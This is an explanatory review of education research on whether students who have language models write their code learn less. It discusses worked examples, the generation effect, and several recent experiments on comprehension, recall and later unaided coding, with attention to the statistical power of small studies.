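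A much larger sample didn't settle the order of the skills. *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022) analysed four exams from a Python course with more than 600 students. For each exam, it compared 151 arrangements of four skills (putting lines in order, tracing, explaining and writing) to see which best fitted the marks. The arrangement that Lopez and colleagues had proposed ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th on the four exams. Several quite different arrangements fitted about equally well because all four skills were closely correlated. Fowler and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell from exam marks at a single moment which skill to teach first, and that they should randomly assign students to learn the skills in different orders.

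Fowler and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Kumar in which students took code-writing tests before and after a session of tracing problems. Their writing improved significantly, specifically in their use of correct syntax. This shows transfer from reading to writing, but students can pick up syntax from any correct program. According to Soloway, beginners' main difficulty is putting plans together.

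Xie and colleagues (2019) split programming into four steps: tracing code, writing correct syntax, recognising common patterns, and writing programs with those patterns. In a small exploratory study, they taught some students the steps one at a time and gave others more conventional materials. Students who learned step by step completed more of the practice exercises and made fewer errors on the final test. The study supports teaching reading before writing, but it gives no evidence that reading can replace writing, because these students practised both.

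Having a language model write the code could also weaken the correlation between reading and writing skill. The students in these studies mostly learned both in the same weeks, by doing the same exercises, so someone with a lot of practice in one usually had a lot in the other. A student who reads a model's solutions and rarely writes code gets much less practice at writing. For that student, a good mark for tracing may be a worse sign of writing ability than the fairly good one it used to be.

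### When studying solutions works better than solving problems

Research on worked examples, which are problems presented with full solutions, is the best reason to think that generated solutions could teach well. John Sweller and Graham Cooper (1985) had students learn algebra either by solving equations or by studying worked examples, each followed by a similar equation to solve. The students who had examples spent much less time practising and afterwards solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. Many later experiments, mostly in mathematics and science, have found that beginners learn more from examples than from problems alone.

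Students in the examples group had solved half as many equations and still became better at solving them, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of Anderson's theory.

Sweller's explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, so a beginner who searches for a solution by trial and error has little attention left for noticing how the solution works. Anderson's evidence about programming fits this. Over a hundred students in introductory LISP classes got more than 30% of their answers wrong, and when one part of a problem became more complex, they made more mistakes in the other parts. BR, too, wrote her first function with an example in front of her.

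A model can produce a worked example for any exercise in seconds and explain it line by line if the student asks. That is better than nothing for a student who would otherwise be stuck on the rainfall problem for an hour and give up. But worked examples help under particular conditions, which usually aren't met when a student hands homework to a model.

A student has to study an example to learn from it. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1989) listened to students thinking aloud as they learned mechanics from worked examples. The students who later solved the most problems had explained more of the steps to themselves and had noticed more often when they didn't understand. In the rainfall program, such a student might ask why the check for −999 comes before the test for valid readings and not inside it. Since −999 is negative, a check inside that test would never detect it, and the loop would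 read past the marker. A student who copies the function, runs it and submits it has no reason to ask. Most of the students Lin and colleagues interviewed about programming projects worked more like the student who copies.

Sweller and Cooper's students also had to solve a similar problem after each example. In an experiment with people learning LISP, Trafton and Reiser (1993) found that alternating examples with problems worked better than giving all the examples first and all the problems later. The exercises in a programming course are the problems, so a student who had a model do all 57 exercises in the Japanese course would have 57 examples and no problems left to solve. The student could still pair an example with a problem by studying a generated rainfall function and then writing Soloway's "T" and "F" program alone, but that would be an extra exercise that nobody had assigned.

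Even with the pairing, Sweller and Cooper's students improved only on problems with the same structure as the examples. A student who has learned from examples might therefore look more capable on an exam that requires a familiar loop than on one that requires something new.

Good teaching with examples also involves gradually removing the help, which researchers call fading. An instructor might first show the whole rainfall function, then leave out the check for an empty list, then the body of the loop, and finally provide only the task description. A student who asks a model for the solution gets a complete one in week 14 as easily as in week 1. Models can produce partial solutions too, but the student has to ask for one while a deadline approaches and the full answer is available in the same window.

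As learners gain experience, the advantage of examples shrinks and can reverse. In experiments by Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues, trade apprentices at first learned more from worked examples and later more from solving problems. Someone who already knows how to write a counting loop gains little from reading another one. Students use examples roughly as the research recommends if they read solutions in the first week on a topic and write programs in the third. They do the reverse if they write the easy programs themselves and give a model the assignments that would combine what they have learned. At Virginia Tech, far more students used a model on a hard algorithms homework than on a step-by-step exercise. Hard assignments often introduce new ideas, though, so a student can be experienced with loops and a beginner with an algorithm that uses them.

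The generated code may also be a poor example for a beginner. For the rainfall problem, a model might write the following, where `valid` is a list of the readings that count:

```
return sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

This is good Python, and an experienced programmer would probably prefer it. But `sum` and `len` hide the adding and counting that the exercise is meant to teach. A student can ask for a version with an explicit loop if they know the loop is what they are supposed to learn.

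Research on memory gives some support to having students produce the answer themselves. Slamecka and Graf (1978) showed people pairs of related words. Some people read both words, while others saw the first word and the initial letter of the second, as in "rapid – f", and had to come up with "fast". People remembered the words better when they had produced them. Psychologists call this the generation effect. Bertsch and colleagues (2007) reviewed 86 studies of it and found an average effect size of d = 0.40.

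The generation effect, where learners do better by producing an answer, and the worked-example effect, where they do better by studying one, may apply to different material. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015) argued that producing the answer works better when a learner can deal with each element separately, and that studying an example works better when many elements depend on each other. Their experiments with school geometry supported this. The number of elements depends on the learner, because someone who knows a pattern well can treat it as one element.

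By that reasoning, a beginner should write small pieces, such as a line that adds one to a counter, without seeing the answer first. The full rainfall problem is harder because four of its six subgoals must fit inside one loop. A student who has never combined them could learn more from studying a finished version and then writing a variant. After writing a few such programs, the student would learn more by starting from an empty file.

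## What students understand of code a model wrote for them

A student who has a model write the rainfall function may still understand it. Anderson's theory suggests that reading a semester's worth of generated solutions should make students better at reading code, whether or not they get better at writing it. But they have to read the code with some care, and experiments published in 2026 suggest that many people don't.

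### Learning a new library with a model

The best-known of these experiments, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), tested 52 people, mostly professional or freelance developers. They used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programs, which do other work while they wait for something. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions, starter code, short explanations of the concepts and web search. A random half also had a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see their code, and would write a correct solution to either task on request.

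Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI. It covered concepts, code reading and debugging, but nobody had to write code, because Shen and Tamkin didn't want syntax errors to affect the scores. The experiment is therefore evidence about comprehension but doesn't show how AI affected participants' ability to write code.

People with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average (d = 0.738). If the assistant had no effect on learning, a gap at least that big would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.010). A summary by Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the averages as 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. People with the assistant finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). But four of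 the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with it did.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison in advance, but the pattern makes sense. Both groups got some practice at reading Trio code during the half hour they had it in front of them. The group without the assistant also ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for the group that had it. Fixing some of those errors helps people learn the library. For example, a Trio program that should pause for a second needs the line `await trio.sleep(1)`. A programmer who leaves out `await` gets no pause and a warning that the call was never awaited, and has to work out why. Someone who pastes in correct code never sees the warning, and may not recognise the same fault in a quiz question.

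### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the people with the assistant into six patterns of use.

| What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the model write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
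| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the model write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had the model write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the model check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the average scores were about 69% for the 12 people in the top three rows and about 33% for the 12 in the bottom three. The group without the assistant averaged 67%. Half of the people with the assistant did about as well as those without it, which suggests that the harm comes from particular habits and that learners could avoid it.

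That conclusion may be right, but this table is weak support for it. People chose their own habits, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers. Shen and Tamkin also divided the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring ones after seeing the scores, and with six tiny groups, some will score far above others by chance. The better half of the people without the assistant presumably beat 69%. The 86% comes from two people. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the patterns don't establish cause and effect.

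The best reason to take the patterns seriously is that they match older research. Chi's students learned more from worked examples when they explained the steps to themselves, and the people in the top two rows used the model to do something similar.

Nine people pasted the assistant's code into their own file and nine retyped it by hand. The two groups had similar quiz scores, although retyping took about as long as working without the assistant. Students probably won't learn a program by typing it out.

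### Objections to the experiment

The participants weren't students, and more than half had been programming for at least seven years, though Anthropic's summary calls them mostly junior. People with that much experience already read Python fluently and should learn from generated code more easily than beginners, so first-year students could lose more. On the other hand, picking up a library in an hour is quite different from learning over several months what a loop is. Graham Lee notes in *Opinionated Read* that the least experienced participants, those with one to three years' experience, finished much faster with the assistant and didn't score significantly lower. But there were only four of them in the whole experiment, so that comparison provides almost no evidence.

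Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee of $150. Participants knew that a quiz was coming, but none of them needed Trio for their job. People with a better reason to learn it might have studied the generated code more closely. This is a good objection to any claim that models inevitably harm learning, but a weaker one for students, who may also be rushing to meet a deadline and whose exams are usually weeks away.

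*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* concludes that the experiment can't show whether AI impairs learning, because the two groups differed in more than AI. The coding platform apparently lacked ordinary aids such as code completion, so people without the assistant also had poor tools. In a 20-person pilot, some people without the assistant struggled so much with basic Python syntax that Shen and Tamkin added hints for the main study. The review's conclusion goes too far. Poor tools should have lowered the scores of the group without AI, because time spent on brackets and string formatting left less time for Trio, but that group still scored higher.

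The same review questions whether errors teach people much, because participants who repeatedly had the model fix their code spent the longest on the tasks and learned the least. But Shen and Tamkin's explanation was about errors that people resolve themselves, and these participants had the model resolve theirs.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes two more objections in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. He finds it odd that the experiment used GPT-4o, which was already well behind the best models. A better model would probably have saved people more time. It is less clear that it would have taught them more, because GPT-4o could already write both solutions, and a model that makes fewer mistakes leaves users even less to debug. Better explanations could have helped the people who asked for them.

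Goedecke also objects that some participants retyped the model's code. He calculates that without them, AI users were 25% faster. This is a good reason to ignore the finding that the assistant saved no time, but it doesn't affect the finding about learning, because the people who pasted the code did no better on the quiz.

### Remembering one's own program

Lee and the other reviewer both complain that Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz straight after the tasks and never tested people again. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, did test their participants again. These were 55 computing students at the University of New South Wales who were taking their first programming course or had just finished it. Each student had 30 minutes to complete three C functions of increasing difficulty. 29 students had ChatGPT, and the other 26 had Google search with its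 AI features switched off.

The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the functions and the other group 69%. Students then answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and three markers scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in. The ChatGPT group averaged 41% and the other group 53%. When students answered the same questions online 48 hours later, the averages were 39% and 52%. Both gaps on the questions were statistically significant, with effect sizes of about 0.7 and 0.8.

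The gap was 12 points at the end of the session and 13 points two days later, so the groups forgot at about the same rate. The ChatGPT group must therefore have learned less during the half-hour of programming. A student who delegated an exercise may have little to revise, and would be studying the program for the first time rather than refreshing their memory of it.

The equal forgetting is limited evidence, because neither group forgot more than a point or two and answering the questions the first time gave both groups practice at remembering. There are signs of faster forgetting among ChatGPT users on one question, which asked for a line of the student's own code. The share of them who couldn't recall any part of a line rose from 24% to 41% over the two days (from seven students to 12), while it stayed at 4% in the other group. Bergh and Vassar didn't test whether the difference was significant.

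Students with ChatGPT also felt less responsible for their programs. On average they considered 45% of the code their own, compared with 81% in the other group. They spent 16.4 minutes on the three functions, while the others spent 24.1, so the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking less hard from that of spending less time. This distinction hardly matters to a student deciding whether to delegate, because students delegate to save time.

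Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while the other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar didn't compare the two groups' recall, so the experiment can't show how the average loss was divided between them. If the whole loss came from the 15 who pasted, they would have recalled about 23 points less than students without ChatGPT, nearly twice the average gap. If the loss was the same in both groups, even using ChatGPT to check or debug would have reduced recall.

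A memory test is also an imperfect test of comprehension, because a student might forget a variable's name and still be able to explain the program when it is on the screen.

### Doing more tasks in the same time

Goedecke accepts that people who have a model write their code learn less from each task. But he suggests that they may learn as much overall, because they get through more tasks. If they learn 75% as much from each one, they break even by doing a third more of them in the same time, since 1 ÷ 0.75 is about 1.33. In general,

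learning per hour, compared with working alone = (share of the usual learning per task) ÷ (share of the usual time per task)

If we use quiz scores as a measure of learning, we can make a rough calculation from the two experiments. A result above 1 means that the model's users learn more per hour.

| Group | Learning per task | Time per task | Learning per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Shen and Tamkin's AI users | 50 ÷ 67 = 0.75 | 23 ÷ 25 = 0.92 | 0.81 |
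| Their four who had the model write everything | 39 ÷ 67 = 0.58 | 19.5 ÷ 25 = 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users | 41 ÷ 53 = 0.77 | 16.4 ÷ 24.1 = 0.68 | 1.14 |

Shen and Tamkin's participants learned about a fifth less per hour with the assistant than without it. If Goedecke's 25% means that they would have taken 25% less time without the retyping, they would have learned about as much per hour as those who worked without the assistant. The New South Wales students recalled less in total with ChatGPT but more per minute of work, so the argument is worth taking seriously.

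The calculation overstates the model's advantage per minute, though, because it counts the whole quiz score as learned during the session. Some of Bergh and Vassar's questions covered general programming concepts, which students could have answered beforehand. If prior knowledge accounts for more than about 15 points of each group's score, the advantage disappears.

A bigger problem with applying this argument to students is that their number of exercises is fixed. A developer who finishes early gets another task, so time saved can turn into more practice. The Japanese course set 57 exercises a semester. A student who learned 75% of the usual amount from each would have to do 76 to learn as much. The course doesn't assign the extra 19, and a student who delegated the first 57 to save time isn't likely to ask for them. The argument would apply better to a course that responded to models by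 setting more or larger programs. Goedecke doesn't claim that the argument works, and suspects that there is no substitute for working through code by hand.

### Finding errors in generated code

Memory matters less when people can look at the code, as they can when fixing a real program. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers in this situation. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with a chat model, and only read the task description for a third. The tasks included removing the line break from the end of a piece of text and turning percentages into grades. The researchers then planted errors in the participant's own code, the generated code and a ready-made solution to the third task, for instance by changing a number by one or reversing a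 condition, and asked the participant to find them. Participants didn't expect this, because the researchers had told them the study was about code quality and efficiency.

| | Own code | Code produced with the model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per error found (adjusted estimate) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
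| Found errors that people put down to remembering the code | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Oertel and colleagues tested for significance only on seconds per error, which combines speed and success. People were clearly faster with code they had produced with a model than with unseen code (p < 0.001). The advantage of code they had written themselves over generated code was much less certain, with an estimated 22% less time per error (p = 0.043, 95% confidence interval about 1% to 38%). The gap between 88.5% and 80% of errors found may be real, but they didn't test it separately.

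These results are more encouraging than the others. Prompting for a solution, judging it and fitting it into a project seems to leave people with a fair understanding of a short method. Participants took about 14½ minutes to produce the code with the model, compared with nearly 25 minutes alone, though searching took them half a minute longer.

But the model in this experiment was fairly weak. On the grades task, its first attempt failed in all ten of the researchers' trials, so participants probably had to examine its code and get it fixed. A student with a current model would usually get a working method at once and have less reason to look at it. Participants who relied most on the model also understood least. They took longer to find each error the more of the model's lines they kept and the more of the task description they copied into their prompts, and doing both was worse than doing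 either alone. This analysis was unplanned, but these participants were working much like a student who pastes in an exercise.

In interviews, five participants thought that making mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for errors later. Eight people, mostly less experienced, found the generated code hard to follow, for example because it used functions they didn't know. Beginners may have the same trouble with the `sum` and `len` version of the rainfall function.

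### What "cognitive debt" means for a student

Oertel and colleagues describe the gap as cognitive debt, meaning the difference between how well people understand their software and how well they need to understand it for the work ahead. The term adapts "technical debt", which the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 for the extra work that shipping hasty code creates later. Tavantzis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, attribute a fuller version to the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey. In her model, technical debt is in the code, cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding, and "intent debt" is the loss of any record of what the software was supposed to do and why.

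In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) uses the similar term "comprehension debt" for student projects. In 621 diary entries by 207 students, he found that some accepted code without understanding how it worked or skipped checks, while others used AI to understand the code better. A review, *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), concludes from his work that the amount of AI use is a poor measure of the debt, because a student can delegate a lot and still test and explain everything, or get into trouble by not understanding one vital component.

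Students seem able to make up some of this missing understanding when somebody asks them to. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a course in which student teams built software. Those who wrote their code without AI understood it well throughout, while the heaviest AI users understood very little of theirs in the middle weeks. After instructors pointed this out, comprehension rose in the final weeks. Some teams cut back on AI, but others improved while using it as much as before. This wasn't an experiment, and students may study their code at the end of a project anyway.

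The debt metaphor fits a software team better than a beginner. A team has to maintain its program, so somebody must eventually read the code. Nobody will maintain a student's rainfall program, so the missing skill becomes a problem only when an exam or the next course requires it.

For students, understanding one old program matters less than being able to read and write new ones. The Oertel and New South Wales experiments tested what people knew about particular programs. Shen and Tamkin's quiz came closer to testing a general skill, because its questions were about the library, not the participant's own solution. None of the three tested whether a beginner who had delegated coding to a model for weeks could read an unfamiliar program.

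### Coding agents

In most of these experiments, people used a chat window and had to describe the task and move the answer into their own file. A coding agent is a program that edits the user's files directly on request. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because the user has to do even less.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students at two American colleges build a web page for a game like tic-tac-toe, in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. A random half used an agent. The others used a chatbot instructed to give only a few lines of generic code at a time and to refuse to write the solution. Students then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, with only short extracts of it to look at.

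| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this extract for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

A student who guessed on the second question would be right half the time, so the agent group barely recognised its own code. The results on the third question are more worrying for a teacher, because students often couldn't say what an extract was for even with it in front of them. The agent group did as well as the chatbot group at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that students with an agent understand how the page behaves without understanding the code.

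The agent group's files were about 50% longer, so those students had more to remember. But the difference in comprehension remained after the researchers accounted for how much of the task each student had completed.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own page, such as a reset button and a new way to win. Everyone had the restricted chatbot. The agent group did about 4 percentage points better, but the confidence interval runs from 16 points worse to 24 points better. Balepur and colleagues think that two effects cancelled out. They estimate that starting from a more complete page helped the agent group by about 18 points and that understanding it less well lowered their performance by about 20. This is plausible, but the size of each effect is uncertain because the experiment didn't randomize how well students understood their pages.

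The agent also hid differences between students. In the chatbot group, students who had done better on a quiz about web programming built better pages. In the agent group, weak and strong students got similar marks for the page and differed only in how well they answered questions about the code.

This experiment doesn't show that agents are worse for understanding than chatbots. Its chatbot refused to do the work, so the two tools differed in how much code they wrote as well as in how they delivered it. No group used an ordinary chatbot that would write the whole page, and no group worked without AI. The gap in comprehension was about the same size as in the other experiments, or a little larger (d above 0.8), but the tests and tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

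An agent may be no worse than a chatbot for a student who would delegate anyway. The agent mainly removes the step of copying the answer, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who copied answers by hand learned no more than those who pasted them.

Agents could still widen the average gap by leading more people to delegate. About a third of Shen and Tamkin's participants with a chat assistant never asked it to generate code, and nearly half of the New South Wales students with one wrote their own. In the agent group, 25 of 27 students copied requirements from the task description into a prompt at least once, and such prompts made up 79% of the total. The seven who reviewed and accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who let changes through by sending another prompt averaged 62%. The file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on the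 earlier web programming quiz, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84% on the comprehension questions.

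## Whether students can write code alone after practising with a model

Only a few studies, not including the experiments on comprehension, have measured whether people who had practised with a model could then write a program without one. In most of them, the people who had used a model wrote programs about as good as everyone else's, or did worse by a margin that could be due to chance. But nearly all were small, and experiments of that size often miss a loss of skill that a teacher would care about.

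### Children learning Python with Codex

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, 2023) reports the earliest of these experiments, with 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never used a text-based programming language. The learners attended ten online sessions over three weeks, starting with a lesson and a test in Scratch, a children's language in which users snap blocks together instead of typing code. The researchers paired learners with similar test scores and randomly gave one of each pair a code generator that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model. Codex could solve 41 of the course's 45 tasks from their descriptions alone. After dropouts, 33 learners had Codex and 36 didn't.

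In each task, learners first wrote a short program, and the Codex group could generate code for it. Then everyone had to modify a working program by hand, usually the one they had just submitted. In the rainfall exercise, a learner in the Codex group would have Codex write the function and then change it alone so that negative readings count as dry days. Instructors marked the work as it came in and sent back faulty programs with comments.

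All the learners took an unaided test the day after practice ended and another a week later. Each test had five programs to write, five to modify and 40 multiple-choice questions.

| Average score | Codex group | Group without Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs during practice (Codex available to its group) | 80.1% | 44.4% |
| Modifying programs during practice (no Codex) | 66.2% | 58.4% |
| Writing programs, next day | 61.3% | 62.9% |
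| Modifying programs, next day | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Writing programs, a week later | 59.1% | 49.8% |
| Modifying programs, a week later | 47.5% | 34.8% |

During practice, the Codex group's programs scored nearly twice as high as the other group's, and this was the only statistically significant gap. The two groups were level the next day. A week later, the Codex group scored nine points higher on writing code (p = 0.26). On that test, the group without Codex skipped 33% of the tasks and the Codex group skipped 14%. The Codex group also finished the course more eager to keep programming, so its lead a week later may reflect effort as much as skill.

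The modification tasks are probably the main reason that Codex did no visible harm. A learner who generated every program still had to change up to 45 of them by hand, and it is hard to change a loop without working out what it does. Pairing the tasks this way is close to Sweller and Cooper's method of following each worked example with a problem. Kazemitabaar and colleagues explain their results similarly, using a teaching sequence called use-modify-create, in which beginners run a working program, then change it, and only then write their own. They also acknowledge that learners may have picked up Python's concepts from the modification tasks. A student who submits a generated homework solution has no modification task.

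Learners without Codex who got stuck could skip a code-writing task after 3 to 12 minutes, depending on its difficulty, and then see a correct solution. So the experiment partly compared seeing a solution immediately with seeing one after a failed attempt.

The Codex group also got further through the course. Of its 33 learners, 23 finished all the tasks on lists, the last topic, compared with 9 of the 36 others. Goedecke argues that people who learn less from each task can make up for it by doing more tasks. This argument applies better here than in most courses, because learners who finished a task early moved on to the next one.

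Learners who already knew more gained more from Codex. Among those in the top half on the Scratch test, learners who had practised with Codex averaged 86% on writing programs alone a week later, and those without it averaged 63%. In the bottom half, the averages were 34% and 36%. During practice, the bottom-half learners with Codex had scored 71% on writing and those without it 29%, but this advantage did not make them better at writing programs alone.

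### What the Codex learners did

Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues (2023), in *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks*, studied the logs of the 33 learners who had Codex. On 46% of the tasks, learners generated the whole solution with a single prompt. On 19% they wrote some parts and generated others, on 6% they generated the program piece by piece, and on the rest they mostly wrote the code themselves. On 400 of the 1,379 tasks, they pasted in the task description and submitted the result without writing anything.

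Learners' habits differed a lot. Ten of the 33 submitted unaltered Codex output on fewer than four of the 45 tasks, and 14 did so on more than half. A few used the generated code as a reference. One learner was trying to join a piece of text to a number, which Python doesn't allow directly, and asked Codex for the line. It produced:

```
message = "num is: " + str(num)
```

The learner compared this with the faulty line, saw that `str` was missing, and fixed the program by hand. The researchers found only 26 cases like this among 1,666 uses of Codex.

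Tasks that learners solved with a single prompt got the highest marks for writing and the lowest for the modification that followed. Learners who generate a whole program may not understand it well enough to change it. But learners also used Codex more often on loops and lists than on the basics, and programs with loops are harder to modify whoever wrote them. Weaker learners may also have relied more on single prompts. The logs aren't enough to separate these explanations.

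### University students without a modification step

In two later experiments, students practised with a chatbot and had no modification task after each exercise. In *Generative artificial intelligence-supported programming education*, Li, Liu and Dong (2025) gave 55 physics education students in China two hours to teach themselves Turtle, a Python library for drawing. All had already taken a Python course. The researchers divided them into two groups with similar scores on a Python test. One group could use only a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, and the other could use the rest of the web. The students did five exercises, then wrote two harder drawing programs in 40 minutes with no outside help.

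Two markers scored every program out of 24. On the exercises, the chatbot group averaged 21.1 and the web group 17.8. On the unaided programs, the chatbot group averaged 17.8 and the web group 17.6, so the two groups seem to have learned equally well.

The total is misleading, though, because it adds up six marks, each out of 4, for quite different qualities. On the unaided programs, the chatbot group's median mark was 3.5 for correct logic and 3.25 for doing everything the task required, while the web group's was 4.0 for both. The chatbot group made up the difference on style, such as comments and sensible variable names, with 2.75 to the web group's 1.75. It seems to have picked up the model's tidy style while writing programs that worked less well. Whether the programs worked should count for more in judging production skill.

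The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The p-values for logic and completeness were 0.025 and 0.020, and with six marks to compare, one or two such results can occur by chance. Screen recordings from the practice sessions do fit with the difference. On average, students in the chatbot group wrote code independently 4.4 times, compared with 11.0 in the web group, and pasted code 12.6 times, compared with 6.3.

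Mahmoud, Asare and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Fleeting*, tested object-oriented design, a skill further from copying lines. It involves dividing a system into classes, each of which combines some data with the functions that act on it. A university's records might need one class for students and another for courses, and deciding on the classes is much of the work. They recruited 21 undergraduates at one university who had taken an introductory course but no course on design. They matched most of the students in pairs by experience and grades, and randomly gave one of each pair access to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, during practice. The others had Google search without its AI features.

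Both groups saw a model answer after each practice task. They then did two tasks on their own in the same session and designed a new system on their own within a week. The table gives their median scores, and the share of the allowed time they took.

| Phase | Task | Score: ChatGPT group | Score: search group | Time: ChatGPT group | Time: search group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Write a class for a car | Higher (p = 0.021) | Lower | 37% | 47% |
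| Practice | Design a student records system | Higher (p = 0.008) | Lower | 86% | 91% |
| Same day, unaided | Add mileage to the car class | 83.3% | 83.3% | Less | More |
| Same day, unaided | Add grades to the records system | 49.2% | 65.8% | Slightly less | Slightly more |
| Within a week, unaided | Design an event management system | 32.7% | 51.8% | 50% | 43% |

The groups did equally well on the easy task. The ChatGPT group scored lower on both harder tasks, by 17 points on the same day and 19 within the week, but neither gap was statistically significant, and nor were any of the differences in time. Only 19 students took the last test. Designing the event system is the closest of the five tasks to an ordinary exam question, since students started with only a description.

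Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT acted as a crutch. They support this by tracking individual students, whose scores they sorted into low (under 50%), medium and high (80% or more). Between the practice design task and the final test, five of the nine students in the ChatGPT group dropped at least one level, compared with one of the ten in the search group. The scores on the unaided tasks are better evidence than this comparison. The ChatGPT group had help on the practice task, so its starting scores partly reflected ChatGPT's work, and seven of the ten students in the search group started at the low level and couldn't drop any further.

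Most of the students' prompts weren't requests for a finished answer. In about 27%, students pasted in the problem and asked for a solution. They asked for explanations in 23% and hints in 18%. If the ChatGPT group really did learn less, milder kinds of help may have caused some of the loss, though the researchers didn't test this.

*Efficiency or Understanding?* (Talandron-Felipe, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 30 students in the Philippines. The group without ChatGPT also did better, but the final test was a 20-item quiz, not a programming task.

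### Copilot or a human partner

*Fast and Forgettable* (Gardella, Prather and colleagues, 2026) compared how the same 22 students did after practising with and without AI. Each student spent 20 minutes on four short Python tasks with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor, and 20 minutes on four similar tasks with another student and no AI. About a week later, they came back and did all eight tasks again, alone. They knew there would be a test but not that it would repeat the tasks. Each set of four was scored from 0 to 100, mostly on how many tasks the student finished, with some credit for speed.

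| Average score | Tasks first done with Copilot | Tasks first done with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| First session, with help | 88 | 74 |
| A week later, alone | 67 | 72 |

The five-point gap on the later test could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The 95% confidence interval runs from 17 points worse after Copilot to 7 points better.

Gardella and colleagues also report that scores fell about 19 points more after working with Copilot than after working with a partner (p = 0.054 after correcting for multiple tests). But 14 of those 19 points come from students scoring higher with Copilot in the first session. An assistant that raises students' scores while they have it makes the later drop larger, even if they learn as much as everyone else. Comparing the two unaided scores avoids this problem.

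Nobody in the experiment practised alone, so it can't show whether Copilot is worse than ordinary homework. Earlier research has generally found that students learn more from programming in pairs than alone, so a student who did slightly worse after using Copilot than after working with a partner might still have done as well as one who had worked alone. One participant does seem to have delegated the work to Copilot, pasting in the instructions and reporting not even thinking about the task.

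The later test also repeated the same tasks, so participants could have scored well by remembering particular solutions, whereas a programming exam usually sets new problems. There was no test beforehand, so it's unclear how much of a score of 70 came from practice. In an earlier study, first-year students working alone finished comparable sets of four tasks in about 25 minutes, so many of Gardella's participants could probably have done most of the tasks without having seen them before.

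### What small experiments can miss

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. In a small experiment, chance often produces large differences because a few unusually strong or weak people can move a group's average a long way. A real effect therefore has to be large to count as significant.

There is a simple way to estimate how large. For two groups of n and m people, the smallest effect that an experiment can reliably find is about

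d = 2.8 × √(1/n + 1/m)

"Reliably" here means with an 80% chance. The square root is roughly the standard error of d, which measures how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new people. A result has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero for the experiment to get a significant result 80% of the time. Together these make 2.8. With the 21 students in Mahmoud's practice session, 2.8 × √(1/10 + 1/11) is about 1.2.

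The last column of the next table shows the approximate chance that each experiment would have found a significant result if practising with a model truly lowered scores by half a standard deviation (d = −0.5). On a hypothetical test marked out of 100 with a standard deviation of 16, that would be a drop of eight points.

| Experiment | Group sizes | Smallest effect reliably found (d) | Chance of detecting a true effect of −0.5 |
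|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, same-day tasks | 10 and 11 | 1.2 | 19% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, test within a week | 9 and 10 | 1.3 | 18% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 26 and 26 | 0.8 | 42% |
| Li and colleagues | 27 and 28 | 0.8 | 44% |
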